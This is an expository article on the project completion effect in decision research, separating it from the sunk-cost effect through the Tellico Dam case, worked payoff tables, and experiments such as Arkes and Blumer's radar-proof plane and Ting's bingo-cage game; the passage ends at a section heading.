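# The Project Completion Effect: Why Nearly Finished Projects Are Hard to Stop

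## What the project completion effect is and how it differs from sunk cost

The project completion effect is a greater willingness to continue a project because it is close to finished, however much money has already gone into it. It is one of several proposed reasons why people and organisations persist with projects that are going badly. The best known is the sunk-cost effect, a greater willingness to continue because of what has already been spent. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s that studies of sunk cost often confused the two, as Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) note in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*. They are easy to confuse because a nearly finished project has usually also used up most of its budget, and finishing it is often sensible.

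### A dam at 95 percent

In January 1979 a committee of seven officials met in Washington to decide whether the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, could complete a nearly finished dam. Work on the Tellico Dam in eastern Tennessee had begun in 1967. A federal appeals court stopped it in 1977 because the reservoir would destroy the only known habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 1978, and Congress then created the committee, which could exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the committee could exempt Tellico only if there was no "reasonable and prudent" alternative and if the dam's benefits clearly outweighed those of courses of action that would spare the fish.

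After a short discussion, Charles Schultze, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, proposed denying TVA an exemption. He said the project was "95 percent complete", and that even if one counted only the cost of finishing it against the benefits, "it doesn't pay". The transcript, which the Department of the Interior (1979) published with its staff's analysis, records no argument after that. All seven members voted for his proposal. Congress overruled them within the year. A senator attached an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill, President Carter signed it, and in November, according to TVA, the dam's gates closed.

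Many people near the dam had wanted that. Tennessee's members of Congress had sent the committee the results of a postal poll in which the question began with the statement that the dam was 95 percent complete. Of the 13,046 people who replied, 82 percent favoured finishing it. The poll cannot show whether the completion effect influenced them, because nobody received a version without the figure, some respondents would have wanted a lake at any stage of construction, and only about 7 percent of the 190,000 households answered.

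There is some reason to doubt the figure. The committee's staff put the total cost at $144.8 million, with about $35 million still to be spent, so the project was closer to 76 percent complete by cost. Part of the difference came from a new cost of $14.5 million for spillways that could handle a larger flood than the original design assumed. In *TVA's Tellico Dam*, Canfield (1978) told a House subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that TVA had earlier estimated the cost to finish at only $13 million to $19 million. A project's degree of completion can mean the share of the work that is done or the share reported as done, and the two can differ a good deal.

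### What the terms mean

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action despite evidence that it is failing. The term describes the behaviour, whatever its cause. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) point out in *Why Software Projects Escalate* that escalation is sometimes warranted, although most people use the word for something bad.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered. Not everything spent on a project is sunk. Of the $103 million that had gone into Tellico by early 1977, $22.5 million had paid for the dams, which were worth nothing without a reservoir. Another $25.5 million had gone on land, which TVA could sell. A project's salvage value is what it would be worth if it stopped now, and people argue about it. TVA thought it could recover about $26 million of the Tellico money. Canfield put the spending that might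 still yield some benefit at $56 million, and a group opposed to the dam said $80 million.

The sunk-cost effect is greater willingness to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), who gave the effect its standard definition in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, opened their paper with two senators defending the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. Senator Denton appealed only to sunk cost, arguing that stopping a project with $1.1 billion already in it would be an "unconscionable mishandling" of public money. Senator Sasser objected to stopping "at this late stage of development" and added that doing so would waste the funds already invested. Arkes and Blumer treated both remarks as sunk-cost arguments, but Sasser's argument about lateness could stand without his argument about money. The argument about lateness concerns the completion effect, which is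 greater willingness to continue because the end is near.

### Funding more work and using what is already paid for

Decisions in which nothing remains to be built help show that the two effects differ. Roth and colleagues divide sunk cost research into two kinds of decision. In a utilization decision, the person has already paid for something and chooses whether, or how much, to use it. In a progress decision, the person has started a project and chooses whether to put in more money, without which the project will bring no benefit.

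The cleanest demonstrations of the sunk-cost effect come from utilization decisions, which are choices about using something already paid for. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ski trip to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then learned that the trips fell on the same weekend and neither ticket was refundable. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan, the more expensive but less appealing trip. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned buyers of theatre season tickets to pay full price or get one of two discounts. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference had disappeared by the second half of the season.

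Nearness to completion cannot explain either result. A ski trip is not 90 percent complete, and spending more on it does not bring it closer to completion. The sunk-cost effect can therefore exist without a completion effect, although it does not appear everywhere. Roth and colleagues cite a large field experiment in Zambia in which the price households paid for a water purifier made no difference to how much they used it.

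The sunk-cost effect is harder to isolate in progress decisions. Roth and colleagues combined 98 effect sizes from both kinds of study and found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect overall, with a size that depended on the type of decision. But in a half-built project, past spending and progress increase together, and averaging many studies doesn't remove any confusion between the two in the individual studies. Decisions about whether to continue dams, software systems and new products are progress decisions, so we can't assume that evidence from ski trips applies to them.

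### When finishing is the right choice

Continuing a disappointing project is only a mistake if stopping would be better. The comparison needs four quantities: the probability that the project will succeed, its value once finished, the remaining cost (what its backers must still spend to finish) and the salvage value. The rule is to finish if

(probability of success × value when finished) − remaining cost > salvage value.

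The formula leaves out money already spent, because that money is gone whether or not the project continues. For simplicity, it sets the value of a failed project at zero and leaves out the delay before any return.

A hypothetical project has a budget of $10 million, no salvage value and a steady rate of spending. Partway through, its managers learn that the finished product is certain to bring in $6 million. The project will lose $4 million overall, so nobody would have started it knowing this. Whether to finish it depends on how far the work has advanced. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a project that will return only $0.5 million.

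| Degree of completion | Already spent | Remaining cost | Result of finishing, $6m return | Result of finishing, $0.5m return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1m | $9m | −$3m | −$8.5m |
| 50% | $5m | $5m | +$1m | −$4.5m |
| 90% | $9m | $1m | +$5m | −$0.5m |

With a $6 million return, the managers should stop if the project is 10 percent complete and continue if it is 50 percent complete. The break-even point is 40 percent, where the remaining cost equals the return. An outsider who looked only at the final accounts would see a $4 million loss and might blame the managers for continuing to fund a failing project, but from 40 percent onwards, finishing it was worth the remaining cost.

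With a $0.5 million return, they should stop even when the project is 90 percent complete. This kind of case matters for the completion effect because the low remaining cost does not justify continuing, even if people who know the figures do so. From 95 percent onwards, however, even this project is worth finishing, as is almost any project with a positive return, no salvage value and little left to pay.

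The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway is a real example of the same arithmetic. When the Army Corps of Engineers compared the whole project's benefits with its costs in 1976, the ratio was 1.08 to 1, which made the project barely worth building. By the spring of 1981 the waterway was 53 percent complete, and the Corps put the ratio of remaining benefits to remaining costs at 3 to 1, according to GAO's *To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway* (1981). Much of the money had already been spent, while most of the benefits still depended on finishing. Senator Sasser could have used those numbers to make a reasonable case for finishing the waterway, but he did not.

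A low remaining cost can be an argument for finishing a project, but that argument depends on the forecast of what the finished project will be worth. GAO checked 17 of the largest freight movements on which the Corps had based its estimate. Nine had not materialised, and these accounted for $59.6 million of the $77.5 million in yearly benefits that GAO examined. The remaining cost can also leave out later costs that result from finishing. GAO warned that completing the waterway would create a bottleneck downstream, which would cost an estimated $960 million to remove.

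At Tellico, the decision depended on the land's salvage value. The Department of the Interior's staff expressed all costs and benefits as yearly amounts. The finished reservoir would bring benefits of $6.50 million a year, against $3.19 million for the remaining construction and upkeep. If the land was a sunk cost, as TVA regarded it, finishing would bring a net gain of $3.31 million a year. But the staff counted the land as a cost of finishing, because it was worth about $40 million on the open market, or $4.03 million a year, and flooding it would give up that value. This loss was larger than the gain, so finishing was not worthwhile.

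The result was less certain than the unanimous vote suggests. The staff converted the land's value into a yearly sum at an interest rate of 10 percent, though it used 6⅝ percent for everything else. At the lower rate, the land is worth about $2.8 million a year, and finishing the dam comes out slightly ahead. The department's own wildlife officials valued the land at $2.03 million a year at most. None of these sums includes the fish, the valley's archaeological sites or the appeal of a new lake, which the staff declined to price. Legally, the committee only had to decide whether the dam was clearly better than the alternatives, and on these figures it was hard to say that it was.

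### Why the causes are hard to tell apart

As an ordinary project advances, spending and the degree of completion rise while the remaining cost falls. Uncertainty usually falls too, because each finished stage resolves some doubt about whether the thing can be built and what it will do. If the $10 million project had only a 70 percent chance of the $6 million return at the halfway point, the expected value would have been $4.2 million against a remaining cost of $5 million, and the managers should have stopped. At 90 percent complete, with the doubts resolved, they should finish. Seeing managers abandon projects early and protect them late therefore tells an observer very little about why they do so.

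Ting (2009), in a dissertation titled *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, argues that much of the classic evidence on escalation has this flaw. In the best-known experiment, which Barry Staw published in 1976, participants played an executive at a company that had put $10 million into one of its two divisions. The division then did badly for five years, and participants had to allocate more money. Those who had made the original choice gave the failing division more than those who had inherited it. But Staw's scenario contained no information about how close the division was to any goal or what a further dollar would earn. Ting argues that people make their own assumptions about both. They may take heavy spending as a sign that the goal is near or the prize is large, so their choice may reflect a reasonable guess about the future rather than devotion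 to past spending.

Researchers have studied three causes of escalation far more than the others, according to *The psychology of project termination*: the sunk-cost effect, self-justification (the wish to defend one's earlier decision) and project completion. For the question of what nearness does, the rival explanations come down to these:

- **A motive to finish.** Being close to the end itself makes people want to get there, whether because finishing replaces the original purpose (goal substitution) or because motivation rises as a goal gets nearer (the goal gradient).
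- **Sound economics or better information.** People continue because little remains to pay or because they now have good reason to expect success, and they would stop if the figures were bad enough.
- **Past spending.** People continue because of what they have already put in, and the project's nearness to completion is incidental.

The second explanation does not require anyone to make a mistake. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, simulated how managers recommit resources and found that apparent escalation could occur without any mistaken decision. This does not prove that real managers avoid such mistakes, but it means that repeated investment is weak evidence of bias.

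The evidence for the sunk cost explanation is also mixed. Ting cites experiments in which participants who could follow costs and payoffs over repeated investments became more inclined to quit as their sunk costs grew, the opposite of what the sunk cost effect predicts. Studies that gave participants a single decision and less information tended to find the usual effect.

Progress, past spending and remaining cost usually change together, so an experimenter has to vary them separately to tell the explanations apart. In the invented project, setting the return at $0.5 million removes the economic reason to finish at 90 percent, but people might still continue because of either the motive to finish or the $9 million already spent. To separate these two, the experimenter needs to compare two projects that have each used $9 million, one 90 percent complete and the other, badly over budget, only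 10 percent complete. Participants will assume that the second needs far more money, so both descriptions must give the same remaining cost, chance of success, value when finished and salvage value. If people still prefer to continue the project at 90 percent, nearness to completion is the likely explanation. To test the effect of past spending, the experimenter keeps progress fixed and varies the amount spent.

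If a project that is 10% complete and one that is 90% complete both need another $1 million, the remaining nine-tenths of the work on the first costs as much as the final tenth of the second. This is unusual, and participants who find it hard to believe may substitute their own estimates of the remaining cost, so that completion is again confounded with cost. Researchers therefore need to state the figures, but that is not quite enough. It also helps to ask participants what they think finishing will cost and how likely they think success is.

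### Gates

Outside the laboratory, organisations often decide whether to continue, change, hold or stop a project at planned reviews called gates. A long project may pass through several gates. The launch gate is the last one before an organisation releases a product or system. When Schmidt (1996) wrote a dissertation on these reviews in new-product development, they had received "scant research attention".

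By then almost all the work is done, so every influence described above favours release. This is partly justified. If $0.1 million remains to pay and the product will earn $0.5 million, the rule favours launching it, however poor an investment it was. But a finished product can have negative value. If releasing it will lead to a recall that costs $2 million, the right decision is to stop, even if the project is 99 percent complete. A launch gate may stop very few projects because it misses those it should stop, or because earlier gates have already stopped most of them. Its stop rate (the share of all projects that it stops) is therefore a poor guide to its stopping strength (the share that it stops of those it should).

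## The unfinished aeroplane: experiments that separate progress from money spent

Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine that they ran an airline company developing a plane that conventional radar couldn't detect. When the work was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and far more economical. Forty-one of the students chose to spend the last 10 percent of the research funds on finishing their own plane.

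Another 60 students read about a company that had not started building a radar-proof plane. An employee suggested spending the last $1 million of the research budget on one, although the same superior rival was already on sale. Only ten students agreed. Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to sunk cost, because the first company had already spent millions on its plane and the second had spent nothing.

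The first company had also done nine-tenths of the work. Students who read about it learned both that most of the money was gone and that the plane was nearly ready, and their answers don't show which fact influenced them. The amount still to pay was about $1 million in both versions, so a lower remaining cost can't explain the gap by itself. But that $1 million would complete a $10 million plane in one version and pay for an entire plane in the other.

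Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and wrote a third version, in which the unstarted plane would cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students said yes. The researchers took this as proof that the students had not simply turned down a cheap, inferior product.

| Version | Already spent | Degree of completion | Remaining cost | Total cost of the plane | Students who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
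| Unfinished plane | about $9m | 90% | about $1m | $10m | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| Unstarted, $1m plane | nothing | 0% | $1m | $1m | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Unstarted, $10m plane | nothing | 0% | $10m | $10m | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The third version made the planes equal in price, but it also made the new project ten times as expensive to complete as the old one. Neither comparison keeps both the product and the remaining cost the same. A better one would offer students another firm's plane, already 90 percent complete, which their company could take over for nothing and finish for $1 million. The plane and the remaining cost would then be the same, but their company would have spent nothing so far. If most students still chose to finish the plane, sunk cost could not be the reason.

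Arkes and Blumer acknowledged some of this, calling their more complex stories "less pure" than the ski trips and theatre tickets. They wrote that ruling out every other explanation in every story was virtually impossible, and based their confidence on the consistent pattern across all the studies. But that consistency doesn't help much to separate progress from money spent, because the ski and theatre studies did not involve finishing anything.

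Arkes and Blumer explained the effect with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. According to the theory, each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root. A company that has lost nothing feels one unit of pain when it loses $1 million. For a company already down $9 million, the same loss raises the total from 3 units to about 3.16, so it hurts only about a sixth as much. The second company will therefore accept gambles that the first would refuse. Stopping also makes the loss certain, and people find certain losses especially unpleasant. Arkes and Blumer added that people who stop have to admit they wasted the earlier money.

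If reluctance to stop depends on money spent and not on progress, a company that has spent $9 million should be just as reluctant whether its plane is nearly finished or barely begun. To test this, an experimenter has to vary spending and progress separately.

### A rising line with three possible causes

Garland moved towards this in 1990 by varying the amount spent in finer steps. In that experiment, 407 business students read about a project that had used between 10 and 90 percent of a $10 million budget, then said how willing they were to put in more. According to Roth and colleagues, willingness rose in a straight line with the share of the budget already spent.

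The result showed that the response to the aeroplane did not depend on the extreme figure of 90 percent, but it could not show that the money spent was the cause. A student who reads that $7 million of a $10 million budget has been spent will probably assume that the work is about 70 percent done and that another $3 million will finish it. Spending, progress and remaining cost therefore all change together along Garland's line.

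A straight line could appear even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose each student guesses what the finished project will be worth and agrees to continue only if the remaining cost is lower. A student who guesses $4 million will refuse when $5 million remains and agree when $3 million remains. If the guesses are spread evenly between zero and $10 million, 10 percent of students will continue when $9 million remains, 50 percent when $5 million remains and 90 percent when $1 million remains. The share who continue would rise in a straight line with past spending, even though no student considered past spending.

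### Crossing money with progress

In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource-Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) report two experiments in which they varied what participants read about money spent and about progress, to separate the two.

A minimal crossed design pairs each of two levels of spending with each of two levels of progress, so it needs four descriptions. The table below shows what two explanations predict for each one. Its third column gives the remaining cost a reader would estimate by assuming the rest of the work will cost as much per unit as the work so far.

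| Already spent | Degree of completion | Implied remaining cost | Willingness if only spending matters | Willingness if only completion matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 10% | $9m | low | low |
| $1m | 90% | $0.1m | low | high |
| $9m | 10% | $81m | high | low |
| $9m | 90% | $1m | high | high |

Garland's 1990 experiment had in effect covered only the cases in the first and last rows and intermediate points between those two cases, where both explanations predict the same result. They predict different results in the middle rows.

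Conlon and Garland found that progress mattered more than money spent. They concluded cautiously that the degree of completion "may dominate any sunk cost effects that are present" in such decisions. When they returned to the study five years later, they wrote more confidently that completion "seemed to be the driving force" behind continued investment. Either way, the result fits poorly with the prospect theory explanation, which predicts that people who have spent more will be keener to continue at every stage of the work.

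The implied remaining costs make the result harder to interpret. A participant who cared only about these costs would seem to show a completion effect. The same participant would also be less willing to continue when more had been spent, because spending more for the same progress implies that the work is expensive. At 10 percent complete, for example, raising past spending from $1 million to $9 million raises the implied remaining cost from $9 million to $81 million.

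A crossed experiment can therefore hide a real sunk-cost effect. If some people continue because they have spent $9 million, while others want to stop because the spending shows that the project is inefficient, the two responses may cancel out. The experimenter would see a strong effect of progress and no effect of money, a pattern that favours the completion explanation.

Instead of extrapolating from past costs, some participants might trust a stated budget of $10 million and assume that the remaining cost is whatever is left of it. After spending $9 million, they would expect to pay $1 million more regardless of progress, so heavy spending would make them more willing to continue and progress would make no difference. This would look like a sunk-cost effect, but it can't explain Conlon and Garland's result. Extrapolation from past costs can explain it, unless the scenario states the remaining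 cost.

### When finishing replaces the original goal

In *Too Close to Quit*, Garland and Conlon (1998) repeated and extended the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. They reported "overwhelming support" for the importance of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect.

The choice of participants makes this evidence stronger than another study of undergraduates would have been. Bank managers know how to judge a request for money, and the Chinese sample makes it less likely that the effect is limited to American students. The effect seems to hold among experienced people and in another country, at least when the projects are imaginary.

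Another possible explanation for the absence of a sunk-cost effect is that business courses teach people to ignore sunk costs, and the MBA students may have recognised the lesson in the scenario. There is no equally familiar rule about ignoring how close a project is to the end, so training could have removed one effect and left the other. The evidence on training is mixed, however. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses showed just as large a sunk-cost effect as others, and Roth and colleagues did not find that familiarity with economic decisions reduced it. But Roth and colleagues also describe a property investment experiment in which MBA students and accountants made better decisions than psychology students.

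Garland and Conlon explained their results by goal substitution, in which people begin a project for some purpose, such as profit, but finishing it "takes increasing precedence over other goals" as the work moves forward. A manager approves a new plane because the company expects to sell it. By the time only the last tenth of the work remains, the aim has become to finish the plane, and news that a competitor sells a better one no longer seems like a reason to stop. They thought this could explain many cases of escalation.

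Goal substitution and the goal gradient both make people keener to continue near the end, but they differ in what the person wants. Under the goal gradient, a manager still wants profit and pushes harder because it seems close, so the manager has no reason to push if the profit disappears. Under goal substitution, finishing has become the goal, and the manager will want to finish even without the profit.

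Garland and Conlon based their conclusion on participants' intentions to invest, which rose with progress but did not vary with past spending. That pattern fits goal substitution, in which finishing gradually replaces profit as the goal, but it also fits participants working out that little remained to pay. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by varying the expected profit at several stages of a project. If goal substitution occurs, bad news about profit should affect early decisions strongly and late ones weakly. Asking participants what they were trying to achieve would also help.

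If finishing does become the goal, people may hide bad news about a project as well as approve more money for it. In three studies, one of groups and two of individuals, *The Consequences of Completion* (Jensen and colleagues, 2011) linked higher completion to both further investment and greater willingness to conceal negative information. Concealment is a greater problem for an organisation than one manager's bias, because the people who review a project usually depend on its managers for the facts.

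### Evidence that past spending also counts

By 2001, researchers had two competing explanations for why people escalate, one based on sunk costs and the other on completion. In *Looking forward and looking back*, Moon (2001) proposed that past spending and a "need to complete" act on people at the same time. The responses of 340 participants supported this. Each factor influenced commitment separately, and the two also had a joint effect.

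In a joint effect, or interaction, the influence of one factor depends on the level of the other. For example, an extra $8 million of past spending might raise willingness to continue by 5 points in a project that has barely begun and by 20 points in one that is nearly finished. The question of whether money or progress is the "real" cause would then have no general answer, because the effect of money would depend on how close the project is to completion.

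Moon also found that the effect of past spending followed a curve, whereas in Garland's 1990 experiment it followed a straight line. Both findings suggest why other experimenters might miss the sunk-cost effect. If spending matters only at some stages of a project, or only within a certain range of amounts, the measured effect could be close to zero when experimenters average over all stages or compare two badly chosen amounts.

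Moon's data did not support a model based on marginal utility, the extra benefit that a person gets from one more unit of something. This counts somewhat against the idea that participants were just weighing the next investment against its return. It doesn't rule out every economic explanation, because someone can estimate the remaining cost or the chance of success without following that particular model. (Keil and others made the same comparison of money and progress with scenarios about software projects.)

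### Time already spent

Time spent on a project also usually goes along with progress. Someone who has worked on an essay for ten hours is normally closer to finishing it than someone who has worked for one. Dredge, Delgado and colleagues (2018), at the University of Idaho, suspected that an earlier finding about "sunk time" had come from this overlap. In *Effects of Sunk Time and Project Completion on Decisions to Continue*, they varied the time spent and the degree of completion and found no significant effect of either. Decisions were more strongly related to completion than to time, but because neither effect was significant, this is weak evidence that completion matters.

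Billings and Thorsteinson (2023), in *Sunk Cost and Completion Effects in Progress Decisions Involving Time*, used ten scenarios and found effects of both time already spent and completion, with completion the stronger predictor. Using ten scenarios makes it less likely that a peculiarity of one story produced the result, which is a concern in a field that has relied heavily on a single aeroplane scenario.

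The same two researchers also ran five studies with seven samples. In the first two samples, they found strong completion effects and weaker effects of time spent. They then widened the range of activities and again found both effects. Time already spent had a larger influence when the goal was to accomplish something, such as writing a paper for a class, than when it was to enjoy something, such as watching a television show.

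A lack of time can be a good reason to continue a project that is going badly. A student who is halfway through a weak paper the night before the deadline, for example, may not have time to write another. In their third study, the researchers therefore told participants that they had enough time to complete an alternative project. Both effects remained, so a shortage of time does not seem to explain them.

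In the fourth study, the researchers measured behaviour and found no effect of time spent. They found none in the fifth study either, when they turned the same test into a written scenario. The absence of an effect may therefore have had more to do with the task than with people exaggerating the effect when they answer questions about imaginary situations. Together, the five studies suggest a small effect of time already spent, and completion may account for at least part of it.

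In *Sunk Cost Effects of Time and Effort*, Billings (2021) used an online reading task to test whether people would stay with their first choice or switch. Neither the time and effort they had invested nor how enjoyable the task was made a significant difference. Bogdanov (2026) describes a series of direct replications, published in 2010, that failed to reproduce an apparent effect of mental work already done, and reports that researchers still disagree about whether such effort produces a sunk-cost effect.

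Past spending has also had a weaker effect in some tests of behaviour than in written scenarios. In *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Friedman and colleagues had people play a computer game in which they dug for treasure on an island or paid to move to another. The cost of moving was sometimes high and sometimes low, so players influenced by past spending should have stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach. The researchers tried nine variations, including different displays and ways of learning what an island was worth, and found a "surprisingly small and erratic" effect.

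The treasure game separated money from progress, because paying more to reach an island did not mean that a player had dug any more of it. Money had little influence. We would expect this result if progress had produced much of the apparent sunk-cost effect in scenarios about unfinished projects, but also if people behave more sensibly in a repeated game, where they can learn from their results, than in a single decision about an aeroplane.

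*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that survey research has documented the sunk-cost effect well, but that evidence from behaviour is "limited and inconsistent". This contrast does not by itself favour the completion effect, because Conlon and Garland's case for that effect also depended on what people said they would do with hypothetical money.

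### What the meta-analyses can separate

Roth and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They searched seven databases and found about 45 studies that met their criteria. For each result, they divided the difference between the high-spending and low-spending groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers varied. This put studies that had asked different questions on a common scale. The sunk-cost effect was especially large among young people and students.

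Roth and colleagues' averages could not separate the effect of completion from that of spending where the underlying experiments had not separated them. They warned that their figures were net effects, which other influences might have affected, especially for decisions about continuing a project. They recorded whether studies had confounding factors, but no one can recover the effect of progress from a study that never varied it separately from spending.

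They also included only studies in which the experimenter had varied the amount of money spent. That was reasonable for a review of sunk costs, but it means their average cannot be used to estimate the completion effect or to tell whether it is larger than the sunk-cost effect. The large effect among students adds to the uncertainty, because much of the evidence about unfinished projects comes from students.

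Roth and colleagues cite a broader meta-analysis of escalation, published by Sleesman and colleagues in 2012, for the view that the sunk-cost effect is only one of several drivers. Such a review can calculate a separate average for each driver, but if the experiments used to calculate the average for money also varied progress, that average will include some of the effect of progress. Comparisons within crossed experiments such as Conlon and Garland's and Moon's are a better guide to the relative strength of money and progress, but those experiments disagree about whether money matters once progress is known.

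### What participants assume about the payoff

Arkes and Blumer saw "no obvious economic reason" to finish the radar-proof plane, but their students may have seen one. Arkes and Blumer told them that a rival's plane was faster and more economical, but not what the unfinished plane would earn, so each student had to guess.

In another version of the experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. The 76 students who read about the unfinished plane averaged 41, and the 82 who read about the unstarted $1 million plane averaged 34. Arkes and Blumer described the higher figure as inflated, and said they could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or whether people became optimistic to justify continuing.

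A higher estimate for the nearly finished plane may be reasonable. The competitor's success would hurt both planes in the market, but engineers have presumably solved most of the technical problems in a plane that is 90 percent complete, while an unstarted one might never work. In any case, a difference of 7 points seems small beside the gap between the 85 percent of students who would finish the plane and the 17 percent who would start one.

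Students gave the project a 41 percent chance of success on average, even with a better plane on sale, so they did not regard it as hopeless. At those odds, with $1 million left to spend and no salvage value in the unfinished plane, finishing pays if a successful plane would bring in more than about $2.4 million. A company that had already budgeted $10 million for development could reasonably hope for that much.

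Starting a $10 million plane with a 34 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if a successful plane would return more than $29 million. A student who expected it to earn $5 million should therefore finish the old project and refuse to start the new one, as most students did. That expectation does not explain why 50 of 60 students refused to start a plane for $1 million, unless they thought such a cheap plane would earn less, a possibility that had worried Arkes and Blumer.

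The same problem affects the experiments that varied money spent and progress independently. If a scenario leaves out the payoff, participants may assume that a project that is 90 percent complete has better prospects than one that is 10 percent complete, either because its team has proved competent or because they think an organisation would have cancelled a hopeless project earlier. They would then prefer the advanced project for its expected return, and the experimenter would record that preference as a completion effect.

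Stating the remaining cost would not prevent this. In the decisive case, participants know that finishing will cost more than it returns. Later experimenters created such cases with a property development and a bingo cage.

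## The property development and the bingo cage: finishing at a known loss

Guesses about the payoff can also produce an apparent sunk-cost effect. In a 1995 experiment, Heath found that higher past spending made participants more eager to continue only when the experimenter didn't tell them the payoff for reaching the goal. According to Ting's description of the experiment, these participants assumed that a larger investment would bring a larger payoff. Stating a price or a prize removes the need to guess.

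### A property development with an expected price

In *Deciding Whether to Complete or Terminate an Unfinished Project*, Boehne and Paese (2000) called their experiments a "strong test" of the idea that completion drives escalation. Participants decided whether to put more money into a property development that was either 10 or 90 percent complete. Boehne and Paese also varied the expected sale price and whether past spending was low or high. According to Ting, participants were willing to invest more at 90 percent but not at 10 percent, and the amount already spent had no effect.

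This agrees with Conlon and Garland's finding that progress matters more than money spent. Including the expected price also separates developments that are worth finishing from those that are not. A hypothetical example shows why that is necessary. Suppose finishing costs a developer another $1 million, whatever the stage. The work has ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of going to plan, and if any step fails the developer gets nothing. At 10 percent complete, nine steps remain, and the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. At 90 percent complete, one step remains and the chance is 90 percent. The table gives the expected result of finishing, which is the chance of success times the price, minus the $1 million.

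| Expected sale price | 10% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|
| $2m | −$0.23m | +$0.80m |
| $0.8m | −$0.69m | −$0.28m |

At a price of $2 million, a developer who cares only about money should stop at 10 percent and finish at 90 percent, even though the price and the remaining cost are the same at both stages. An experimenter could easily mistake this pattern for a completion effect. A price of $0.8 million is lower than the remaining cost, so finishing would lose money even if success were certain. Anyone who still finishes at 90 percent either wants something other than the expected return or doesn't believe the price.

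Ting's summary gives the results by degree of completion and by spending, but not by sale price. It supports the claim that nearness to completion mattered more than past spending. It does not show whether participants knowingly finished at a loss, because a group that finished only when the price was good would still have been more willing, on average, to finish at 90 percent completion.

Participants may also have reasonably doubted the sale price, since it is only a forecast and an owner who finishes a building in a weak market can sometimes rent it out and sell later. Players in a game of chance have less reason for such doubts because they can work out the odds themselves.

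### Paying to draw a ball

In 2009, Ting used a bingo cage to run a game of this kind with 186 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. On each of 30 trials, participants could pay for up to ten draws to try to get one winning ball. Balls did not go back into the cage, so the chance of winning rose with every miss, and prices rose too. Before each draw, the experimenter showed participants how much they had spent on that trial, and they chose whether to go on.

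In Ting's example, the winning ball was worth 500 points and the first paid draw cost 38. With ten balls in the cage, the chance of winning was 0.10, so the draw was worth 0.10 × 500 = 50 points on average, 12 more than it cost. The gain shrank with each later draw.

| Paid draw | Balls left | Price of the draw | Average winnings from the draw | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 38 | 50 | +12 |
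| 3 | 8 | 52 | 62.5 | +10.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 76 | 83.3 | +7.3 |
| 6 | 5 | 95 | 100 | +5 |
| 7 | 4 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 170 | 166.7 | −3.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 260 | 250 | −10 |
| 10 | 1 | 532 | 500 | −32 |

The seventh draw breaks even, and the eighth loses. The chance to draw again doesn't justify the eighth, because the later draws lose as well. The tenth is the clearest case, since a player who has missed nine times can only spend 532 points to get a certain 500.

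One group started with ten balls in the cage and paid from the first draw. The other started with fifteen and drew the first five for free. If all five missed, the second group also had ten balls left, had spent nothing on the trial and faced the same prices as the first. From then on, the continuation rule prescribed the same choice for both groups at every draw. The groups differed in how far they had come, because at the first paid draw a third of the balls were already out of the larger cage and none were out of the smaller one.

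The game therefore varies progress while keeping the remaining cost, the chance of success, the prize and past spending the same, which is hard to do in the aeroplane and property stories.

### What the free draws changed

Participants who had begun with free draws took 5.32 paid draws on average, compared with 4.75 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, but the free draws explained only about 3 percent of the variance in how long people persisted.

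Both averages are below six, though the sixth draw was still worth buying. So the typical participant in either group stopped too early, and the free draws brought people closer to the best stopping point. The averages suggest that progress makes people persist, but they don't show anyone persisting at a loss.

Ting ran a separate analysis of whether participants went past the seventh paid draw. The only significant influence Ting found was the free draws, which made going past that draw more likely. The coefficient was 0.51, which in the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes means the odds were about 1.7 times as high. Ting does not report the percentages, so the analysis shows the direction of the effect but not how often participants did so.

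These figures may understate the effect. That group drew five of the fifteen balls for free, so in about a third of its trials the winning ball should have turned up before anyone paid. Those trials could never reach an eighth paid draw. Ting writes that the analysis included all trials. If so, it would have counted these as trials in which participants stopped in time.

The averages also leave out five of the participants who matter most, because they won on all 30 trials. Ting could calculate an average only from trials that ended without a win, since there is no way to tell how long a winner would have continued. Luck is a poor explanation for their record. A player who always pays for the next draw eventually wins, so these five had probably almost never given up. Ting did include them in the analysis of draws past the seventh, which left out only two people, who had refused to pay for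 any draw.

### Small losses and worthless points

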